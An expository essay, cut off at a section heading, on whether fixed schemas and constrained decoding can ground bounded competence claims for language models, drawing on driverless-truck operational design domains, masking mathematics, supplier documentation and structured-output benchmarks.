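# Fixed schemas and constrained outputs as a basis for bounded competence claims about language models

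## What a bounded competence claim is and why language models lack one

A competence claim states, with evidence, that a system performs a named task to a stated standard under stated conditions. Engineers and regulators use roughly this kind of claim for aircraft parts, medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The claims are bounded, so permission to run a self-driving truck on a Texas highway in fair weather does not imply that it can drive on a city street in snow.

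Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come without such a claim. They accept and can produce almost any text, and their makers sell them for uses that nobody has listed in advance. Many businesses, though, use them in much narrower roles. The surrounding software requires the model to pick one category from a fixed list, fill in named fields, or choose one of a few permitted actions, and it rejects any other output. Engineers call the machine-readable description of those fields, types and permitted values a schema. Whether a model restricted in this way could support a claim like the truck's depends on what goes into that claim.

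### What a driverless truck's claim contains

The central notion is the operational design domain, or ODD, which aviation authorities have since borrowed for machine-learning components. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry by the British standards body, takes its definition from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed. It includes limits on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Features at Levels 3 and 4 operate only when all of a limited set of conditions hold, and only Level 5 features drive everywhere.

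*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, describes an ODD as setting the boundaries within which a system has to work properly, while the environment itself stays open and highly complex. An ODD does not list every situation a vehicle might meet, which nobody could do even for one road. Testers try to cover the essential scenarios inside the boundaries.

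Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives a practical example of a bounded competence claim. Aurora Innovation makes a self-driving system for heavy trucks, and it published the report shortly before it sent driverless trucks onto the road between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. The task is deliberately limited to hauling trailers between a terminal in south Dallas and one in north Houston. Both terminals lie outside dense urban areas, which reduces driving off the highway, and Aurora controls the inspections at each end.

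At launch, Aurora's truck could drive at up to 75 mph in sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph, but not on icy roads. Aurora's engineers knew they had not designed the system for ice, so the company keeps its trucks off the road when there is ice. The claim can therefore exclude ice without anyone having solved the problem of driving on it. Bad weather of all kinds constrained the company's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to Aurora (2026). The company has widened the domain one software release at a time. The first release covered Dallas to Houston, the next added night driving, and the third added El Paso. In February 2026, after more than four million tests, Aurora added a lane of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, along with driving in rain, fog and heavy wind.

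The performance standard is the loosest part. Aurora's top-line claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads", and a board of the company's own senior leaders decides what is acceptable. If a requirement fails its test, the board can have the risk resolved or reduced, or accept it. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) noted that, without federal rules on autonomy, American companies settle this question for themselves. Rules elsewhere are firmer, at least on paper. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. One of the legal texts is still pending, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object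 to a draft received on July 28 before it counts as adopted. The comparison with a human driver also leaves room for judgment. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver is, and would not presume any method better than another.

Aurora supports its top-line claim with a safety case, a structured argument that breaks the claim into hundreds of smaller claims, each with its own support. Aurora closes each smaller claim once the evidence for it meets expectations. A safety case does not automatically carry over to new conditions, and Aurora expects to need a separate one for each use, vehicle type and ODD, according to its *Welcome to Safety Case 101*.

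Much of the evidence comes from simulation, because the most dangerous situations are the rarest on the road. Engineers replay and vary recorded events, and generate thousands of crash scenarios from a federal catalogue of collision types. On test tracks, they stage situations they seldom or never meet in traffic, such as a person lying in the lane. They also reconstructed fatal collisions that involved human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of these, the system could have been driving the vehicle that set off the collision, and Aurora reports that it would have prevented all 29. This is the company's own result, and because it covers only the kind of crashes that people cause, it can't be used to identify crashes that only a machine would cause.

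Road mileage is a slow check on that. By January 2026 the trucks had covered 250,000 driverless miles with no collision that Aurora attributes to its system. If all those miles were alike, that record would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one such collision in about 83,000 miles. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) put the total at 440,000 miles by June.

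A competence claim that holds only under certain conditions is of little use if the vehicle cannot detect when those conditions fail. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle should therefore operate safely within the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. Aurora's software blocks routes outside the operational design domain, and various triggers catch conditions that no written restriction covers. If a sensor is too dirty to clean, or a storm exceeds the limits, the truck slows down or pulls over, where possible at a preselected spot off the highway, and a remote specialist can review the situation. Engineers call the end state of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition.

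Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) describes another fallback, for a Level 3 system in passenger cars. The document gives Drive Pilot's ODD as medium to dense traffic on access-controlled highways in fair weather, and the system will not engage outside it even if the driver tries. When conditions change, the system prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, it brings the car to a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. The ODD also has legal force. The California Department of Motor Vehicles requires a manufacturer to identify the ODD before it grants a deployment permit, and its permit for Drive Pilot lists the regions whose highways are covered.

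Aurora also tracks the version of every software and hardware component, including those it buys from others, so that only tested and approved changes reach a truck. If other changes got through, the evidence would no longer describe the system on the truck.

The York guidance also advises that a manufacturer that cannot show enough safety within its chosen conditions may need to restrict them further. The case for tightly structured language models rests on the same idea, that a system nobody can vouch for on a whole job should be given a smaller one.

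### Why a language model has no such claim

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Its input is a sequence of tokens called the prompt. In a commercial product the prompt usually holds the operator's instructions, the user's message and any documents the task requires, all in one stream. From this sequence the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *s*ᵢ, its probability is

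*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator can often choose. At a low temperature nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token; at a high one it spreads out. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers.

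With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies of just 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the good ones. Most questions have many acceptable replies, so someone has to read and judge each one. The inputs are also open-ended. A chatbot may get a question about tax law, then a poem to translate, then a photograph of a rash.

A general-purpose language model lacks nearly every part of the claim made for the truck. It has no single task and no list of conditions. A benchmark score is evidence about only one set of questions, and nobody knows how those relate to what a given user will ask. In the vocabulary of J3016, the model is presented to users as something like a Level 5 feature, good for all conditions, without the argument that would justify the label.

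Perhaps the worst gap is in detecting when a prompt falls outside what a model does well. The truck's operator can measure wind speed independently of how well the truck drives. A language model processes such a prompt the same way as any other and produces fluent text. Training can teach it to decline some requests, but those refusals come from the same process whose reliability is in doubt. There is also no agreed equivalent of pulling over, although saying "I don't know" and transferring the user to a human are obvious candidates.

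The discussion so far concerns the model on its own, but models are deployed as part of systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models together with an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects them with any other components. A competence claim that can't be defended for a model alone might hold for a system whose interface tightly restricts inputs and outputs.

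### Khlaaf's proposal to give AI systems an ODD

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extended the ODD from driving to AI in general. The paper observed that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties and ignore the setting in which it will operate. Khlaaf argued that this has made the risks of general-purpose models "intractable" to evaluate, because the models have too many applications, each with its own risks. Ignoring the setting also leaves deployers unable to tell at what point a model stops behaving as intended.

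Khlaaf compared AI to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and no standard procedure exists for approving a "generic" vehicle across all domains. Khlaaf saw no reason to treat AI differently, and thought it unproductive to assume that someone must first work out how to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task. Khlaaf instead called for a risk assessment of each intended use.

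Khlaaf's ODD has five categories, which users can extend:

- the application domain, such as finance, law or human health;
- the people involved, from end users to those whose data went into training;
- the "vector", meaning the components and interfaces through which a harm can arise or spread;
- protected characteristics such as age, disability and language;
- the organisation's assets, including its data and its money.

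Within the envelope that these describe, assessors identify hazards and rate each by multiplying its probability by its severity.

The multiplication needs a probability, which the proposal does not provide. Khlaaf left estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope and called it an open problem, arguing that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. The proposal's categories are also harder to measure than a truck's. An anemometer can show that the wind has passed 25 mph, but no comparable instrument can show that a conversation has drifted from "Productivity and Education" into "Human Health". So the proposal gives a good reason for drawing a boundary and a vocabulary for describing it, but no way to enforce it or measure errors inside it. Fixed schemas and lists of actions look attractive here because ordinary software can enforce them.

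Khlaaf also distinguished meeting a specification from being safe, which limits what any competence claim can show. In safety engineering, a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still cause harm. For example, a shop's software might apply an unfair refund policy without a single mistake.

### A shop's email pipeline

For example, an online shop might receive a few thousand customer emails a week. Its software puts each email in a prompt with instructions, and a language model returns a short record. The record contains one of five labels: damaged item, late delivery, return, billing question, or other. It also contains three details from the email: the order number, the order date and the amount paid. Finally, it specifies one of four actions: refund up to $50, replace the item, ask the customer for information, or hand the email to a person. Ordinary software reads the record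 and carries out the action.

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle from order 48213 arrived cracked, that it cost $38, and that they would like a refund. A good record has the label "damaged item", the right order number and amount, and the refund as its action. The shop can use constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that could not lead to a permitted record, so the model cannot write an apology or other free text instead.

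The set of permitted records is finite but large. Although there are only 20 combinations of label and action, the schema allows about 73 trillion different records if order numbers have five digits, dates reach back two years and amounts run up to $500 in steps of a cent. But a clerk with access to the order system can now check each field and mark it right or wrong, which is rarely possible with free text.

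The shop would like to be able to claim that, for customer emails in English about orders from the past two years, the pipeline chooses the right label and an appropriate action at least 98% of the time, and that it passes all other emails to a person. The figures are only illustrative. The claim includes a task, conditions, a standard and a fallback. To support it, the shop needs evidence and some way of recognising the "other emails".

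The schema does not directly support this statement, because it limits what the system can produce and not what arrives in the inbox, whereas an ODD limits the conditions a system has to handle. A truck's computer can only steer, brake and accelerate, but that is not evidence that it drives well. If structure is to support the shop's claim, it has to do so indirectly.

### Five premises and three readings

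Spelled out, the argument from structure to competence needs five premises.

1. **Only outputs from a known set can occur.** Every record carries one of the five labels and one of the four actions, and nothing else reaches the shop's other systems.
2. **A valid output means what its field says.** A record is schema-valid if it conforms to the schema, whether or not its contents are true. The kettle email gave no order date. If the schema insists on one, a date will appear in the record, and the premise holds only if it is the real one.
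3. **Inputs can be delimited and departures noticed.** Anyone can write to the shop's address, in any language and about anything. The shop needs its own version of the wind limit, and of the triggers that catch what the limits missed.
4. **The error rate inside those limits can be bounded.** From a sample of emails that its staff have checked, the shop has to infer how often the pipeline will be wrong on emails that it has yet to receive.
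5. **What the shop measured is what keeps running.** Aurora controls the versions of its own software. A shop that rents a model over the internet depends on its supplier for this, and its own staff may also edit the prompt.

The premises depend on one another. An error rate is a rate over a population of cases, so the fourth premise is meaningless unless the third specifies which emails count. The first makes errors easier to count, since a clerk can compare a label with the correct one but would have to interpret a paragraph. If the second fails, the shop can still measure the pipeline. The failure will show up as a worse result if the clerks compare the records with the truth and not just with the schema.

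People who find the argument persuasive may draw three different conclusions from it. The strongest is that *structure is enough*. On this view, a good model will choose competently once the schema has reduced the job to a handful of choices, so the deployment's claim is justified. A more modest conclusion is that *structure only contains harm*. The shop gets a containment guarantee, a limit on possible harm that holds whatever the model outputs, because other software enforces it. For example, if the payment system rejects any refund above $50, no record can trigger a larger one. This guarantee is valuable, but a pipeline that has it can still handle emails badly. The third conclusion is that *structure makes competence measurable*. On this view, the schema does not make the model any better at reading emails, but it turns a vague question about quality into one that a test can answer.

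Suppose a program that picks permitted values at random replaces the language model. Every record is still schema-valid and the $50 limit still applies, so the containment reading holds. The label is now right about one time in five, which a test on a few hundred emails would quickly show, so the measurability reading holds too. The boldest reading fails if taken literally. Its defenders have to add that present-day models, unlike the random program, are good enough at tasks this small. That may well be true of many such tasks, but it is a claim about how the models behave, and the schema is no evidence for it.

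## What constrained decoding guarantees about the form of an output

The argument from structure to competence assumes that only outputs from a known set can occur. Constrained decoding is the usual way to make this true. It changes how a language model's next token is chosen, but not the model itself. For a small record like the shop's, it comes close to ensuring that the assumption holds. For larger schemas, the guarantee has more gaps than its name suggests, and suppliers document most of them.

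### From a schema to a mask

Most schemas describe records in JSON, a text format in which curly braces enclose named fields. Developers write these schemas in a standard language called JSON Schema. A simplified version of the shop's record might have one field, the action, with three permitted values.

Software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted text and no other. For this record two rules are enough:

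- *record* → `{"action": "` *action* `"}`
- *action* → `refund` or `replace` or `other`

It then compiles the grammar into an automaton, an abstract machine that reads a text one character at a time. The machine's state shows how much of the record is complete, and each state has a list of the characters that may come next. Just after the opening quotation mark of the action, for example, the list contains only "r" and "o".

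A machine with a fixed number of states can handle a flat record like this one, but not records nested to arbitrary depth, because it would have to keep count of the open braces. Such records need a context-free grammar, whose automaton has a stack to record each opening brace. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives this as the reason the company chose context-free grammars over the finite-state machines that some other tools use.

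Language models write tokens, and one token can contain several characters, such as a brace and a quotation mark. Before each step, the software therefore works out which tokens in the vocabulary the automaton could read from its current state and still reach a complete record. The result is a mask, a list with a 1 for every permitted token and a 0 for every other. The mask changes from step to step. For example, it permits an opening brace at the start of a record but not in the middle of a field's name, and it blocks the token that ends the reply until the record is complete.

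If token *i* has the probability *p*ᵢ and the mask entry *m*ᵢ, its new probability is

*p*′ᵢ = *m*ᵢ *p*ᵢ / Σⱼ *m*ⱼ *p*ⱼ

The numerator removes the blocked tokens, and the denominator rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, which is called renormalisation. For simplicity, suppose that the whole reply should be one of the three action words, that each word is a single token, and that the model tends to begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry to hear that".

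| Next token | Probability before | Mask | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| replace | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| other | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| I | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The permitted tokens had a combined probability of 0.20, so renormalisation multiplies each token's probability by five. "Refund" remains twice as likely as "replace". The model had put the other 80% of its probability on a prose reply, and ruling out such a likely reply can change which answer the model gives as well as the answer's format.

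The software computes the mask from the schema and what the model has written so far, without using the customer's email. The method therefore works with any model at any temperature, and it would work just as well if the email were blank. For the same reason, it can't check whether a value is true.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Constrained decoding guarantees that an output conforms to the intended schema if generation runs until the model produces its end token and the grammar that the software enforces permits exactly the outputs that the schema permits.

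Within those conditions, the guarantee holds for every output. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its newest model, trained to follow complicated schemas, matched them 93% of the time on the company's own benchmark, and that adding the mask raised this to 100%. Although the 93% success rate might differ on other schemas, the mask's construction implies a 100% match wherever the conditions hold.

The enforced grammar can be looser or stricter than the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of constrained decoding tools, calls a tool under-constrained if it allows outputs that the schema forbids. The shop might then receive a record with a negative amount. A tool is over-constrained if it blocks outputs that the schema permits, which can be harder to spot. If a faulty grammar left out "replace", for example, no customer would get a new kettle, even though every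 record would be valid.

Most schemas permit infinitely many records, so no finite test can show that a grammar and a schema match exactly. The shop has to either trust its supplier that they match or check each record after the model writes it.

### Prompting, JSON mode and validation

The simplest way to get structured output is to describe the required format in the prompt. The model can still generate tokens that break the format, so a developer can only report how often it complied.

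JSON mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, guarantees well-formed JSON but not any particular fields, so a record containing only `{"mood": "annoyed"}` would pass. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, recommends schemas wherever a model supports them. It also warns that in JSON mode, a model may keep producing spaces until it reaches its token limit if it is not told to write JSON. JSON allows spaces, so a constraint on form alone does not prevent this.

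A third approach, validate-and-retry, lets the model write freely. Ordinary software then checks the finished text against the schema, rejects it if it does not conform, and asks again, often with the error message attached. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, NeurIPS 2025) describes this as the same guarantee enforced at a different point. A mask stops the model from producing an invalid record, whereas here the model may produce one but the shop does not accept it. A validator can check the whole of JSON Schema, including rules that no practical grammar captures. However, retrying takes extra time, and it is possible that no attempt succeeds.

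The two approaches work well together. If the shop masks and then validates, it may have to retry when the grammar is under-constrained, but no invalid record reaches the payment system. Emails that never produce a valid record go to a member of staff, a fallback the shop's claim needs anyway.

### Exits in the suppliers' documentation

Suppliers list several situations in which their structured modes do not return a record that conforms to the schema. The simplest is truncation, which happens when a record reaches the request's maximum number of output tokens and is cut off, perhaps in the middle of an order number.

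A model may also refuse a request on safety grounds. A customer's email about a kettle could conceivably trigger a refusal if it threatened someone. According to *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the refusal message then takes precedence over the schema. The response is marked as a refusal but has status code 200, which normally means success, so software that checks only the status code will miss the refusal. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field.

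These exits are easy to handle because the response indicates them. Anthropic documents another that the response does not indicate. Claude may return a value from a fixed list with different capitalisation, typically in the first letter of a word after a space. The shop's label "late delivery" could come back as "late Delivery", and software that looks for an exact match would not find one. The defect is small, but it means that a fixed list does not guarantee the capitalisation of its labels. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare values.

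Unsupported schema keywords cause subtler problems. Suppose the shop adds a refund amount to its record, with a maximum of 50. OpenAI's current guide lists maximum values as supported, except for models that a customer has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data). Anthropic does not support them, and a schema that contains one produces an error. Most of Anthropic's software libraries avoid the error by moving the limit from the schema to the field's description, so the model is asked to respect the limit but the decoder does not enforce it. Many of the libraries then check the reply against the original schema, but at least one TypeScript helper moves the limit without checking the reply. A developer who uses that helper could read "maximum: 50" in the shop's code and believe that the decoder enforces it. Databricks' *Structured outputs* notes that its service also does not enforce keywords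 such as the maximum length of a text.

The remaining limit is size, because compiling a grammar takes time and memory, and both can grow much faster than the schema. Anthropic estimates that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar.

| Supplier | Documented limits on a schema |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values |
| Anthropic | 24 optional fields, 16 fields with alternative types, 180 seconds to compile |
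| Databricks | 64 keys |

Google doesn't publish a limit on schema complexity for its Gemini models. *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes a warning that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and complains that developers have to find the limit by trial and error.

The shop's five-field record is far below all of these limits, but a hospital form or a tax return might approach them. Anthropic's limit of 16 fields with alternative types is the most awkward, because a field that can hold either a date or null (no value) counts towards it. A developer with a long form may have to choose between enforcing the schema and letting every field be empty. For requests with many tools (operations the model can call), Anthropic suggests enforcing only the critical schemas and relying on the model to follow the simpler ones without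 enforcement, so the output is not guaranteed to match those.

### How many real schemas the tools can enforce

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas that people had written for real software, including schemas for function calls and Kubernetes configuration files, and thousands from GitHub. They sorted the schemas into ten sets and left the easiest and hardest sets out of their experiments. They tested four open-source tools (Guidance, Outlines, Llama.cpp and XGrammar) and the built-in modes of OpenAI and Gemini. They ran the open-source tools with a one-billion-parameter model.

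They measured each tool's declared coverage, which is the share of schemas it accepts without an error, and its empirical coverage, which is the share for which the model's output then passes an independent validator. Dividing empirical coverage by declared coverage gives a compliance rate, which estimates how far a developer can trust a tool once it has accepted a schema.

The tools differed widely in how many schemas they accepted and how fully they enforced them. OpenAI accepted only 13% of the medium-sized GitHub schemas, but 92% of the outputs for those were valid. XGrammar accepted 79%, but only 66% of the outputs were valid. A separate test with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features, helps to explain the difference. XGrammar had compilation errors in only 3 categories but was under-constrained in 38, meaning that it allowed outputs the schema forbids.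 Guidance had compilation errors in 25 and was under-constrained in one. A tool that accepts a schema may therefore be ignoring parts of it, so a developer learns more from a tool that rejects what it cannot enforce.

The benchmark also tests quality on three reasoning tasks, where a model with eight billion parameters scored up to 3.7 percentage points higher with constraints than without, although earlier work had reported lower scores with constraints.

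Lee and colleagues used the same 9,558 schemas to compare structured modes with validate-and-retry. With OpenAI's structured mode, the small model GPT-5 nano produced valid output for 50.2% of the schemas. Without that mode, it produced valid output for 86% at the first attempt and 94% after up to five retries with error messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced valid output for 77.9% in structured mode and 98% with retries. Validate-and-retry typically added one to three seconds per schema.

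The table shows some of the two studies' results, each given as the share of schemas with valid output. The first three columns of figures come from Geng and colleagues, and the last two come from Lee and colleagues.

| Schemas | Small model, prompt only | Small model with Guidance | OpenAI's mode, early 2025 | OpenAI's mode, GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 nano, validate and retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
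| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 29% | 74% | 99% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 12% | 59% | 98% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 9% | 33% | 96% |

The studies used different set-ups, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but OpenAI's coverage seems to have grown considerably between them. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* reports that Gemini also supports more schema features than before, such as recursive schemas and numeric limits. Exact coverage figures for commercial services therefore go out of date quickly.

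*Good-Enough Structured Generation* attributes the gap partly to theory, since some JSON Schema rules go beyond what context-free grammars can express, and partly to engineering problems, such as tokens that cross the boundaries between grammar symbols. It concludes that, as models improve, validating outputs may be more practical than building ever more elaborate decoders. This is persuasive for hard schemas but less so for the shop. The benchmark counts every schema equally, however rarely anyone uses it, and the structured modes already handle nearly all function-call schemas, which most resemble the shop's. The shop also has only one schema and can find out in an afternoon whether its supplier accepts it, so the coverage rate over thousands of other schemas matters very little.

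The strongest evidence that a structured mode can make valid output less likely comes from larger tasks. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, February 2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to fill in records from 35 PDF documents. Its five schemas ranged from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for company financial filings. The models produced valid records in 107 of 210 attempts when the schema was in the prompt, but in only 77 when it was given through the suppliers' structured modes.

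The structured modes rejected some schemas before the model had written anything, which explains most of the apparent conflict with the guarantee that a mask removes only invalid outputs. All three suppliers refused the 31-field résumé schema, so valid résumé records fell from 26 of 42 to none, accounting for 26 of the net loss of 30. No model produced a valid record for the 369-field schema in either mode. A mask would have prevented some of the prompt-only failures, including 31 records that were invalid because of a stray comma.

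Results also varied by supplier. Anthropic's two models each produced 5 valid records out of 35, all of them for sports results. The share of fields that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got right on research papers rose from 6% to 51%, while GPT-5's share on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement may hurt on long records because a model that is running out of room cannot skip the remaining mandatory fields and finish early, but they did not test this explanation separately.

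These models date from late 2025, and a rerun would probably give different numbers. Still, suppliers have been documented rejecting schemas. For a competence claim, this is one of the better ways to fail, because it happens during development, before any customer is involved. The danger is that the developer might then go back to plain prompting and still describe the output as guaranteed.

*ExtractBench* also shows that validity can be a poor guide to content. Sports results had the highest rate of valid records, 27 of 30, but only 12.5% of their fields passed the comparison with human annotations. The scoring was strict, since a discrepancy in one athlete's entry could fail a whole list.

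### Constraints on types and meaning

A context-free grammar describes the form of a text, but some rules a shop might want relate one part of a record to another, such as a rule that a refund cannot exceed the amount paid. A validator can check this rule with a single comparison, but an automaton that enforced it through states alone would need a separate state for every amount it might have to store, which runs to thousands even in this example.

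Research on semantic constrained decoding moves such comparisons into the decoder. Most of it concerns computer programs, because programming languages have precise rules that go well beyond grammar. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design as a monitor that checks, for each candidate token, whether the output could still be completed acceptably. Ordinary constrained decoding requires the finished text to be grammatical, and a semantic monitor also requires it to satisfy another specification.

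Types are the simplest case. If a program declares that a variable holds text, a type-constrained decoder stops the model from assigning it a number, even though the grammar would allow one. Mündler and colleagues built such a decoder in 2025. That same year, Nagy and colleagues released ChopChop, which lets users program their own semantic rules.

AGDecode extends the approach to safety properties of C programs. One of its examples is a fragment that allocates memory and stores the result of dividing 16 by a number in it. The fragment is grammatical and its types are correct, but the program may crash if the allocation failed or the number is zero, and nothing the model writes afterwards can fix this. AGDecode permits the division only where the program has established that the number is not zero, for instance by testing it first.

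To decide this, the software treats the unwritten parts of the program as holes, translates the language's rules into logical constraints, and passes them to a solver that looks for a way to fill the holes. Maghera and colleagues prove that the method blocks exactly the right tokens if the solver is ideal. Real solvers sometimes return no answer, and the decoder can then either block the token, which is safe but may exclude good programs, or continue and settle the question later.

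Formal constraints can therefore cover much more than braces and field names. A decoder or validator can enforce any formal rule about the output and the data available to it, if the check is fast enough. The shop could require that the order date is in the past and that the order number exists in its database. It could even build a new grammar for each email that allows only order numbers appearing in that email. Each rule would catch errors that a plain five-digit pattern lets through. But suppose a customer writes that order 48213 arrived safely and that the kettle from order 48731 is cracked. Both numbers satisfy all these rules, and picking the right one requires understanding the sentence.

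## How output constraints change the answers a model gives

A mask cannot determine which of two order numbers belongs to the cracked kettle, but it can affect which one the model writes. A language model forms its answer as it writes, so blocking some tokens can change the answer as well as its format. Researchers have argued since 2024 about how much this reduces accuracy. Much of their disagreement is about whether a right answer in an unusable record counts as right.

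### Masking and true conditioning

One way to restrict a model to valid outputs is to take its probabilities for complete replies, discard every invalid reply, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Statisticians call this conditioning on validity. Masking token by token gives a different result.

Suppose the model has to label the email about the kettle, and each word is one token. It starts its label with "damaged" 90% of the time and "return" 10% of the time. After "damaged", it usually writes "kettle", which is not on the shop's list, and writes the permitted "item" only 10% of the time. After "return", it stops, as the list requires, 90% of the time.

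| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Both together | True conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| damaged | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 50% | 90% |
| return | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 50% | 10% |

Without the mask, the model would produce each of the two valid labels 9% of the time, so conditioning on a valid label gives each a probability of 50%. The mask allows both first words, because each can lead to a valid label. The model therefore writes "damaged" 90% of the time, and the mask then allows only "item". The result is "damaged item" 90% of the time instead of 50%, because masking does not account for how unlikely "item" was.

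Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, described this distortion and proposed a correction. If *p*(*w*) is the model's probability for the next token *w*, true conditioning gives it the probability

*q*(*w*) = *p*(*w*) *c*(*w*) / Σᵥ *p*(*v*) *c*(*v*)

where *c*(*w*) is the chance that the model, writing freely after *w*, would end up with a valid output. A mask in effect sets *c* to 1 wherever any valid ending exists and to 0 elsewhere. The exact value is out of reach in practice, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible endings.

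Park and colleagues asked the open model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it did so about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only 00000. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%.

Their correction, ASAp, generates many outputs and records how much probability led to invalid endings. Its estimates of *c* start at the mask's values and converge on the exact ones, but only over many samples. Later methods are meant to take less computation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of sampling from distributions that are hard to compute. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2025), Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues accept some distortion to reduce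 computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on, so that training rewards the outputs the model will actually produce.

The shop already has an exact method in validate-and-retry. If it discards invalid labels and repeats the same request, the labels that survive follow the true conditional distribution. In the example only 18% of attempts would pass, so a label would take five or six attempts on average. (Adding an error message to the request changes the prompt, and the equivalence no longer holds.)

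True conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities for the permitted answers, but those probabilities can favor a wrong answer. Masking produces the kettle's correct label, "damaged item", more often than conditioning does, because it redirects the model to that label when the model starts to write "damaged kettle". With the binary strings, masking did harm. The distortion from masking is a reason to test a deployment, and its effect on accuracy is hard to predict. The distortion disappears if every permitted answer is a single token and the model would finish the record properly after any of them. It also shrinks if the prompt lists the labels, since the model is then likely to write them without a mask.

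### Three causes of lost accuracy

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions lowered models' scores on reasoning tasks but could raise them on classification. Kurt disputed the evaluation in *Say What You Mean*, a reply published by the structured-generation company .txt. The models in that exchange are long out of date, but the effect of a schema is still hard to evaluate because switching to one from free text changes up to three things at once.

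Output constraints may change a model's answers in three ways. First, a prompt that asks for JSON may change how the model works through a problem, even if no software enforces the format. Second, software may enforce the format by masking tokens that would violate it. Third, a schema may leave no room for reasoning. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so the intermediate steps it writes down serve as its working. If a schema has a field for the answer but none for the working, the model has to answer at once.

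In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the first two causes by keeping the prompt fixed and switching the mask on and off. They gave six open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) questions in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in four formats. Requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the mask lowered them by only 1.6.

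Reddy, Walker and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), which tested six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on 500 competition mathematics problems. Asking for JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. The largest model got 76.0% right in free text, 70.8% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 47.6% when a mask enforced it.

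Newer commercial models seem to lose less accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did about as well or slightly better when asked for a format. In one exception, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when a mask enforced XML, another text format, because the model filled the answer field with remarks about solving the problem. It did fine with JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that such models look immune only because the tests are too easy for them, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

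### Right answers and usable records

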